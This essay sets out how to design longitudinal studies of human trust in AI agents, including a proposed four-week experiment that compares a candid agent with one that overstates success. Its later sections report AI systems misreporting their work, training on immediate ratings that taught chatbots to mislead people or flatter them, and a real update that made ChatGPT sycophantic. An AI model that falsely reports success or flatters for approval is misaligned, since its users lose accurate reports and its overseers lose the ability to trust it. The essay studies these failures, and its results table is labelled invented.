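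A linear model of trust works only over a short period. *Authorship Drift* (2026) found that trust in a writing assistant rose by 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while people's confidence in their own ability fell by 0.115. At that rate, someone whose trust began at 4.5 would pass the top of the scale on the 23rd turn. For a long study, researchers can instead fit the recovery curve with a mixed-effects model and let *T*₀, *T*_final and *k* vary between people.

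Repeated measurements also let researchers separate differences in trust and reliance between people from changes within one person, which a single survey cannot do. Suppose Ana always rates an agent 6 and delegates most of her work, while Ben always rates it 3 and delegates little. Trust and delegation are correlated across the two people, but this doesn't suggest that Ben would delegate more if his trust rose. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) enters each participant's average trust and their departures from that average as separate predictors. The second predictor tests whether the same person delegates more when their trust is higher than usual.

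People's starting points can matter more to their trust than anything that happens later. In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) had 53 people search images for soldiers with an AI's help, in five sessions two days apart. Their best 12-variable model explained 70% of the variance in trust. Removing the rating that participants gave before the first image reduced this to 52%, and removing the participants' identities reduced it to 61%. Removing any measure of how often the AI had disagreed with people, or how often they had followed it, lowered the figure by about two percentage points at most. Because the model used participants' identities, it would probably predict trust less accurately for new people.

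### How many occasions and how many people

If researchers measure trust on only two occasions, they can calculate only a difference. They need at least three occasions to fit a straight line and check the fit, and four for a simple curve. The recovery curve has three unknowns, so fitting it requires at least three measurements after the error, and checking the fit requires a fourth. The model with a drop and two slopes requires several measurements both before and after the error.

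These minimums are enough to estimate averages but not to describe individuals. Parsons and McCormick (2024), in *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, simulated 200 people with known slopes, with noise making up half the variance of each measurement. Even two occasions gave an unbiased estimate of the average slope. But the correlation between people's estimated and true slopes was only 0.41 with two occasions and 0.57 with three. Simulating 2,000 people instead of 200 did not improve the typical correlation. A three-session study can therefore show that an apology helped on average, but it is poor evidence about which users forgive quickly.

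Boscardin, Sebok-Syer and Pusic (2022), in *Statistical points and pitfalls*, give about 100 people as the usual minimum for a growth model. A better figure depends on the number of occasions. Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, show how to combine the two. For a comparison of slopes between two groups of equal size, with the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference, their result is roughly

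$$n \approx \frac{16}{\delta^2 \alpha} \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{variance of true slopes}}{\text{variance of true slopes} + \text{error variance of each person's slope}}$$

where *n* is the number of people per group and δ is the difference between the groups' average slopes, in standard deviations of people's true slopes. The reliability α runs from 0 to 1. It rises with more occasions because each person's slope becomes more precise.

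Suppose true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1 points per session, ratings scatter around each person's line with a standard deviation of 0.7, and an apology raises the slope by 0.05 points per session.

| Sessions | Reliability α | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 1,630 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 380 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 70 |
| No limit | 1 | 64 |

The first few extra sessions reduce the required sample by hundreds of participants, but no number of sessions reduces it below 64, because people's true rates of change differ. The benefit of adding participants has no such limit. Raudenbush and Liu also show that extra sessions help most when the change is curved, as in a recovery.

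Spreading the same five sessions over twice as much time also reduces the requirement from 380 people per group to about 140, because each person's trust has longer to move away from its starting level. This holds only while trust keeps changing at a steady rate. Once a recovery has levelled off, extending the study improves the estimate of the final level but not of how fast trust recovered.

### When the users who leave differ from those who stay

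Suppose sixty users rate their trust in an agent at 5 on a seven-point scale and forty rate it at 3, a mean of 4.2. A month later, half of those who answered 3 have left. The remaining eighty give the same ratings as before, but the mean is now 4.5. A chart of monthly averages would wrongly suggest that trust had recovered.

Attrition can also make a good repair look bad. Suppose this happens in a group that received no apology, while in an otherwise identical group an apology leads all but ten of the low raters to stay. The mean is then 4.3 in the apology group and 4.5 in the group without an apology, because more dissatisfied people remain in the apology group's data.

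Comparing only people who answered both times removes the false rise in the first example, but the result describes only those who stayed. A mixed-effects model does better because it also uses the earlier ratings of those who left. In that example, it would estimate that the twenty people who left would still rate their trust in the agent at about 3, giving an overall mean near 4.2.

But the model can't account for events that nobody reported. Suppose the twenty who leave had rated the agent at 5, then caught it in a false report, would now have rated it 2, and quit before the next survey. The true mean is 3.6, but because their last recorded rating is 5, the model would estimate the mean at about 4.2. This pattern is likely in studies of machine errors.

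Researchers can limit the problem by asking one trust question immediately after each error and another when someone leaves. They should report how many people left each group and how those people last rated the system. They can also calculate the range of results that the missing answers could produce. In the first example, the full-group mean would be 3.8 if everyone who left now gave the lowest rating and 5.0 if they all gave the highest. A conclusion that holds across that range doesn't depend on how the people who left would have answered.

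*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) reports on PLANT, an experiment from the early 2020s that began with a pilot of one session a week for seven weeks. Of the 75 participants, 13 finished, equivalent to losing about a quarter of those remaining each week. Finishers received a certificate and a chance to win one of ten €200 prizes.

For the main study, the researchers cut the duration from seven weeks to seven working days, replaced the lottery with a guaranteed payment for finishing and a bonus for correct answers, and recruited through an online platform instead of their university. Any of these changes could have improved retention, so the pilot doesn't prove that seven weeks is too long, although it does show that a lottery is a weak incentive to return.

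Tolmeijer and colleagues ran three sessions over four days, and 203 of the 255 people who started completed all three. Of those who started, 83% returned for the second session, and 96% of those returned for the third. Participants earned £7.50 an hour plus a £1 bonus for returning, which was twice the most they could earn in one session for finding the right house. Most of those who dropped out did so before the second session, so a researcher could hold a short introductory session first and randomly assign only those who return.

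Similar numbers of people finished each sequence of good and bad advice, so there is no sign that bad advice drove people out of the study. But the study paid people to return, so those who would have abandoned a real product after a bad session had a reason to come back.

Researchers can separate leaving the system from leaving the study by paying participants for each survey, whether or not they still use the system, and recording the date they stop using it. They can then analyse abandonment as a result and still measure how much those participants trust the system.

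### Questionnaires, novelty and other AI systems

A weekly question about how often an agent is wrong may prompt people to check its work. Researchers would then find that users become more careful over time, but the survey itself would have caused the change. They can test for this by randomly choosing some participants to answer only the first and last surveys. If the logs show that these participants check less than the rest, the surveys changed behaviour.

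Another remedy is to give each participant a random part of the questionnaire, or a random half of the survey dates. Because the gaps are random, they don't bias the results as attrition does. They do reduce precision, and Brandmaier (2020) shows that the loss depends on how the gaps combine with the number of occasions, their timing and the attrition rate. In a study of recovery, everyone should answer the surveys right after the error and at the end, with gaps only in between.

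Respondents may also come to interpret questionnaire items differently. In the first week, a developer may rate a coding agent as "reliable" because it doesn't crash. Two months later, the same word may mean that its test reports are true. A fall in the rating from 6 to 5 then partly reflects a stricter standard. Tests of measurement invariance check for this by examining whether, on every occasion, each item has the same relationship to the other items and the same typical score at a given level of trust. These tests can miss a shift that affects all the items equally.

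Two additions to the questionnaire can help researchers deal with shifts in participants' rating standards. Researchers can ask for a number whose meaning stays fixed, such as how many of the agent's next 20 reports will be correct. They can also have participants rate the same short description of an imaginary agent at every session. If the description's average rating falls by half a point, participants' standard has probably risen by about that much.

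Novelty can distort trust ratings at the start of a study. Fer and colleagues found that ratings varied so much in the first session that they left it out of their model, but this also removes the period in which trust forms. It's better to keep the session and give it its own term in the model. Researchers can also let participants use the system for several sessions before staging an error, and randomly vary when the error occurs, for example in the fourth or eighth session. If the earlier error damages trust more, inexperience with the system may be part of the reason.

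Early enthusiasm can turn to disappointment for reasons other than novelty wearing off. In the coding course that Shah and colleagues studied, the shift towards falling trust during the project was significant (p = 0.03). If novelty had caused this, students new to Copilot should have shown it more strongly than those who had used it before. The two groups did not differ significantly, although with 71 students the study could have missed a moderate difference. The project's greater difficulty remains a plausible explanation.

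Participants also learn about AI outside the study. Someone whose trust in a coding agent falls in the third week may have read about another company's agent deleting a database. A comparison group that sees no error will hear the same news, so the difference between the groups still measures the effect of the error, while the change within either group can also reflect the news. Staggering the starting dates helps because the third week of the study then falls in different calendar weeks for different people. Asking participants at each session which other AI systems they have used, and whether they have seen any serious failures, can help explain individual changes.

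### Model updates during a study

Suppose an agent makes an error in week 4, its developer releases a new version in week 5, and trust rises in week 6. The rise could be recovery from the error, a response to a better agent, or both. An update that changes the agent's accuracy also changes how much trust is warranted. If a user thinks the agent is right 82% of the time and an update raises its actual accuracy from 80% to 90%, the user goes from overestimating it by 2 percentage points to underestimating it by 8 without changing their mind.

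| Approach | What it can show | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | How trust changes while the system stays the same | High: participants use an ageing system whose faults nobody fixes |
| Log the versions | How trust changes around each real update | None: users get updates as usual |
| Randomise the update date | How much of the change the update caused | Moderate: some users wait for a version that others already have |

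Freezing the system's version suits an experiment that tests an apology or explanation over a few days or weeks. Over several months, participants' trust may fall because they compare the frozen system with newer ones they use elsewhere. A frozen study also can't show how people react to updates, which is a large omission because experienced logistics planners have described frequent changes as disruptive. Researchers who rent a model from a company need to confirm that the version will stay available until the last session. They must also freeze the model's instructions and tools, since changing these can alter its behaviour as much as changing the version.

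Researchers who don't control the system can only log its changes. They should store the version with every output, because a release date alone doesn't show when each user received the update. Some changes are unannounced, so researchers should also run a fixed set of test tasks every week. With 200 tasks, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would be easy to notice, though one from 80% to 78% would not.

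The growth model can then include a drop or rise at the update and a new slope afterwards, as it does for an error. But everyone usually gets the update at about the same time. If the developer also cut the price or ran an advertising campaign that week, the estimated effect of the update will include the effect of that change too.

Randomly assigning when users get an update lets researchers separate its effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose half the users get the new version in week 5 and the other half in week 8, and average trust in both groups is 4.4 in week 4. By week 7, it has risen to 4.9 among users with the new version and 4.7 among those still waiting. The update then accounts for 0.2 points of the rise, and the other 0.3 points would have happened without it. From week 8, there is no group without the new version to compare against, so this design measures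 only the first three weeks of the update's effect.

People who work together should get the update on the same day, or they will compare versions and may resent the delay. Assigning update dates by team reduces the study's statistical power, because teammates influence one another's trust and so provide less independent evidence than the same number of strangers. Developers should not delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

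The researchers also need to decide what to tell users. An announced update combines a change in the system with a message about it, and the message alone raised trust in Pareek and colleagues' experiment. If the researchers tell only half of each group about the new version on the day it arrives, they can separate the effect of the announcement from that of the improvement. They can also see whether users who weren't told notice that the agent has got better.

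## Planning a study of agents that admit failure or overstate success

An update can change how an agent reports its work as well as how good the work is. Suppose two versions of a coding agent both fail to repair a payment module. One reports that three tests still fail, and the other reports that everything works. Most users will probably prefer the second report on the day they read it. To find out which version serves them better over a month, researchers have to control the errors, let people discover them and keep measuring afterwards. The answer matters for training because developers use people's ratings to shape how agents behave.

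### Ratings before and after the outcome is known

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. In an invented example, a candid report on a failed job scores 4 out of 7 whenever the user rates it. An overstated report scores 6 from users who still believe it and 2 from users who have found the failure. If a share *s* of users have found the failure by the time they rate, the overstated report averages

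$$6(1-s) + 2s = 6 - 4s$$

The overstated report scores higher than the admission of failure until half of the users have discovered the overstatement. A company that trains its agent on ratings collected within a minute of the report would therefore train it to overstate success. If the company asked the same users about the same jobs a week later, it might train the agent to admit failure.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, played by a language model, who couldn't see a product's features and had to ask. In one version of the training, the shopper rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation. In the other, the shopper rated it after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' results got worse. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution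 when none of them did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot twice, and those who bought a product learned between ratings whether it met their requirement. Utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
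| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is effectively a tie, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 with 100 people per group. The immediate ratings failed to show a large difference, but they didn't clearly favour the worse chatbot. The second rating came in the same sitting, so people changed their minds because they learned the outcome, not because days had passed. A short study can therefore detect this change if participants learn the outcome before the last rating.

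Liang and colleagues' explanation for the result is that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot's answer shapes that expectation. Once the user knows the outcome, a misleading answer is much less likely to raise the rating.

An earlier study should be interpreted with more caution. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval, then paid people to judge whether the outputs were right. The judges had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of the reading task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

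In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that the training had cut the reading passages short. In 86–88% of the reading examples, the model did not have enough text to work out the answer. The automatic judge that scored its answers during training was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. They repeated the training in one of the three settings with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain in the other two settings.

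Wen and colleagues' models misled the people who judged them, but the study is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in practice with feedback from a product's users, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT markedly more flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Three days later, the company began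 to withdraw the update. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The incident shows that a test with real users can make the worse version look better if it records only their first reactions. But the update included several changes, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated, and flattery is not the same as a false report of finished work.

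There is less evidence on how ratings change in everyday use. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people use a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate a chatbot conversation straight away, and again when an email on the same subject suggested that they might have acted on the advice. The second rating came 44 hours later on average. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs of ratings and rose in 8 (p = 0.045). It was the only one of five ratings to change significantly, and the change would not be significant after correcting for testing all five. One participant had relied on the chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Other researchers could also ask for the second rating when something relevant happens, rather than after a fixed number of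 days.

### What a 17-minute study found about refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a one-hour version of the planned study. They showed 599 people 18 questions, each with a correct answer, a false answer or a refusal. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. When 2 of the 18 responses were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When 4 were refusals, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

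The participants had no stake in the answers and did not learn during the task which ones were false, so this finding may not justify a company's decision to have its system guess rather than decline to answer.

Users also could not infer anything about the accuracy of the system's other answers from its refusals, because exactly half of the answers given in every group were false, whether or not the system sometimes refused. Nahar and colleagues found that people, correctly in this experiment, did not rate a refusing system's answers as more accurate, and suggest that users did not see refusal as a sign of caution. A candid agent is useful largely because its claims of success are more likely to be true, so a study of candour has to build in that difference.

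### The same work with different reports

In the proposed study, participants run the back office of a fictional shop. An agent matches invoices to payments, updates price lists and drafts delivery schedules. Participants can check any job by opening the source documents, which takes about 90 seconds. They complete two sessions a week for four weeks. Each session has ten jobs and lasts about 40 minutes.

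Researchers randomly assign each person to a candid or an overstating agent. Both groups receive the same 80 pieces of work, which the researchers prepare and store before the study. Comparing real agents that differ in candour would be misleading, because their work may differ too. Smyth and colleagues found that runs with overclaimed reports were more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent opened every file. Storing the work in advance also ensures that the model doesn't change between the first session and the last.

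| Jobs in each session | Candid agent's report | Overstating agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| 6 done correctly | Success | Success |
| 3 failed | Failure | Success |
| 1 failed in a way the agent did not detect | Success | Success |

The overstating agent gives a false report in 40% of jobs, close to the 37% of real reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim. When the candid agent claims success, it is right 6 times out of 7, compared with 6 out of 10 for the overstating agent. The undetected failure makes the candid agent more realistic and lets researchers test whether people stop checking an agent that usually admits its mistakes.

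The researchers can produce both sets of reports with one model. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) varied only the reporting instructions given to six models. The share of responses that falsely claimed success was 22.8% with ordinary instructions, 9.3% with a general request for transparency, and 0.8% when the models had to fill in separate headings for status, evidence, limitations and next action. But these headings make a report easier to read, so both agents in the planned study should use them and write reports of similar length.

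Overstated reports should mix true details with a false conclusion, as real ones often do. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that this solved the problem. But the code skipped every instruction it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment. The user found out that the fix had failed after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

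### What participants do and when researchers measure it

After reading a report, the participant rates their satisfaction from 1 to 7 before opening any files. They can then check the work, and must either accept it or hold it back. Accepting correct work earns 10 points, accepting failed work loses 10, and each check deducts 1. The 10-to-1 ratio is roughly realistic, because when users challenged a false claim in Yang and colleagues' data, dealing with it took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time and 4.3 further user turns, far more than a 90-second check.

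Under this scoring scheme, an agent's candour matters much more to people who don't check its claims of success than to people who do. Someone who accepts every claim of success without checking earns 50 points per ten jobs with the candid agent and 20 with the overstating one. Someone who checks every claim of success earns 53 with the candid agent and 50 with the overstating one. Only a longer study can show how careful people become about checking.

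| When | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| After each report | Satisfaction, checks, time spent checking, acceptance |
| At the start of the next session | Satisfaction with the same reports, once participants have seen the true outcomes |
| After the first session, then at the end of each week | How many of the agent's next 20 jobs the participant expects it to do correctly (the true figure is 12) |
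| At the end of week 4 | Whether the participant chooses the agent for a final paid batch or does the work by hand |

All participants see the outcomes of all ten jobs, including those they held back, at the start of the next session three or four days later. Both groups therefore get the same evidence about the agent's work. Participants see the outcomes of the last session in a short closing questionnaire.

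Participants have to keep using the agent for all four weeks to stay in the study, because anyone who stopped early would see less evidence than the rest. Their final choice shows who would keep using it. Researchers could also ask participants to bid for the use of the agent. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people offered an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool after it had made one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

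The study should record how much participants check the agent's work separately from how much they trust it, because *Verification Without Distrust* found no detectable association between how much chatbot users trusted the system and how much they verified. One of Gebreegziabher and colleagues' participants said that the repeated questions had made them more wary of the chatbot's flattery. To help show whether repeated questions affect the ratings, a random fifth of each group should give ratings only in the first and last sessions.

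### The primary outcome and the comparisons

The primary outcome is discrimination in weeks 3 and 4, by which time participants have seen the results of at least 40 jobs. Each person's score is based on 24 correct and 16 failed jobs.

The candid group has a head start on this measure, because its reports identify three of every four failures. An advantage in the first session would show little more than that people can read. The open question is whether the overstating agent's users catch up by checking, and what the checking costs them. Researchers should therefore make four further comparisons, and name them before collecting data:

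- how the gap in discrimination changes between the first session and weeks 3 and 4
- how satisfaction with the same reports changes once people know the outcomes
- how many points each group earns after paying for its checks
- how often each group accepts the undetected failures, where the two agents' reports are identical

If a study compares only an agent that admits failure with one that overstates success, researchers can't tell whether candour raises trust or overstatement lowers it. They could distinguish these effects by adding a third group whose agent delivers the work without saying whether it succeeded, which would cost 50% more.

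*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports gaps of 15.9 and 20.7 percentage points between conditions in discrimination, meaning how well people told an AI's right moves from its wrong ones. Planning for a gap of 10 points would be safer. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points, a 10-point gap is 0.4 standard deviations, which requires 100 people per group.

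Recruiting 150 participants per group allows for a third of them to drop out. At $15 an hour, the eight sessions cost $80 a person, or $24,000 in total, compared with $3,000 for the first session alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) is a precedent for the length. It held chatbot sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, and ended with 67 participants who had completed all of them and provided reliable data.

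### Consent, debriefing and protection from harm

The researchers deceive participants in this study by deliberately writing false reports. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants learned from the consent form that the study involved some deception and that the researchers would explain it fully at the end. The same warning would work here. It may make participants check more, but both groups would receive it.

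The researchers invent every document in the study, and participants never give the agent their own files. The jobs involve no medical, legal or personal financial advice. Lost points reduce a participant's bonus but not the basic pay. At the end, the researchers top up bonuses so that nobody earns less for being assigned the agent that overstates success.

In the debriefing, the researchers identify every false report, explain why they wrote it and let participants withdraw their data. People who leave early get the same explanation. The candid group also needs a warning, because four weeks with an agent that admits most of its failures could lead people to trust real agents too much.

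### Invented results and the conclusion after one hour

The numbers in this table are invented. They show one way the study could turn out.

| Hypothetical result | Candid, first session | Overstating, first session | Candid, weeks 3–4 | Overstating, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the report (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome (1–7) | not yet known | not yet known | 4.7 | 3.3 |
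| Estimated reliability (actual: 60%) | 62% | 90% | 60% | 68% |
| Correct work accepted | 94% | 95% | 92% | 85% |
| Failed work accepted | 23% | 80% | 18% | 40% |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Checking time per ten jobs | 3 min | 3 min | 4.5 min | 10.5 min |
| Points per ten jobs | 45 | 23 | 45 | 28 |
| Would choose the agent again (first session), did choose it (week 4) | 71% | 88% | 76% | 57% |

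A one-hour study that asked only about satisfaction and future use would have favored the overstating agent, which led 5.8 to 4.6 on satisfaction and 88% to 71% on future use. Even in weeks 3 and 4, people still rate its reports slightly higher when they first see them. They favor the agent that admits failure only when they rate the same reports after seeing the outcomes.

A one-hour study that also scored acceptance would have favoured the candid agent but exaggerated its lasting advantage. The gap in discrimination falls from 0.56 in the first session to 0.29 in weeks 3 and 4, because the overstating agent's users learn to check. This learning closes about half of the gap in discrimination but less than a quarter of the gap in points, since each extra check takes time and loses a point.

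In this invented case, candour also makes people less watchful, though it leaves them better off overall. The candid group accepts 18% of all failures, but that figure combines 4% of the failures the agent admits with 60% of those it doesn't detect. The other group accepts only 40% of the same undetected failures after reading identical reports.

### Results that would count against candour

The clearest evidence against candour would be that it gives no advantage in discrimination in weeks 3 and 4. A non-significant difference wouldn't be enough to show this, because with 100 people per group the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 either side of the estimate. If the researchers decide in advance that an advantage under 0.05 is too small to matter, they could rule out a larger advantage only if the candid group scored about 0.02 lower than the other group. A study meant to show that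 the agents are equivalent needs more than 100 people per group.

Candour could also improve discrimination without helping users. The candid group might earn no more points because it became careless about undetected failures, or because repeated admissions made people hold back good work. If many more people left the candid group, or turned the agent down at the end, its better results would be for a tool that fewer people were willing to use.

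Users might also forgive overstatement. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate descriptions of failures, including false reports. People who had experienced a given kind of failure were more willing to delegate again, by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, than people who found it plausible but had not experienced it. If the planned study found the same pattern, satisfaction with the overstating agent would recover after users discovered the first few overstatements, and most people would choose it again.

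That survey can't show that experience makes people forgiving. People who delegate most also meet the most failures, and Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, which left out anyone who had given up on agents. Their participants also tended to respond to misreporting by checking the work themselves. One explanation is that people may keep using an agent they no longer believe because checking its work is still quicker than doing it. The points and checking times would show whether using an agent this way is worthwhile.

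The design favours candour in one respect, because every failure comes to light within days. A second version should reveal only a quarter of the failures. The overstating agent would then appear to be right 90% of the time, and its users would have less reason to check its work or complain. If they were still more satisfied than the candid agent's users after four weeks, while accepting most of the failed work, the expectation that users come to prefer candour would be wrong for jobs like these, even though the candid agent had served its users better.
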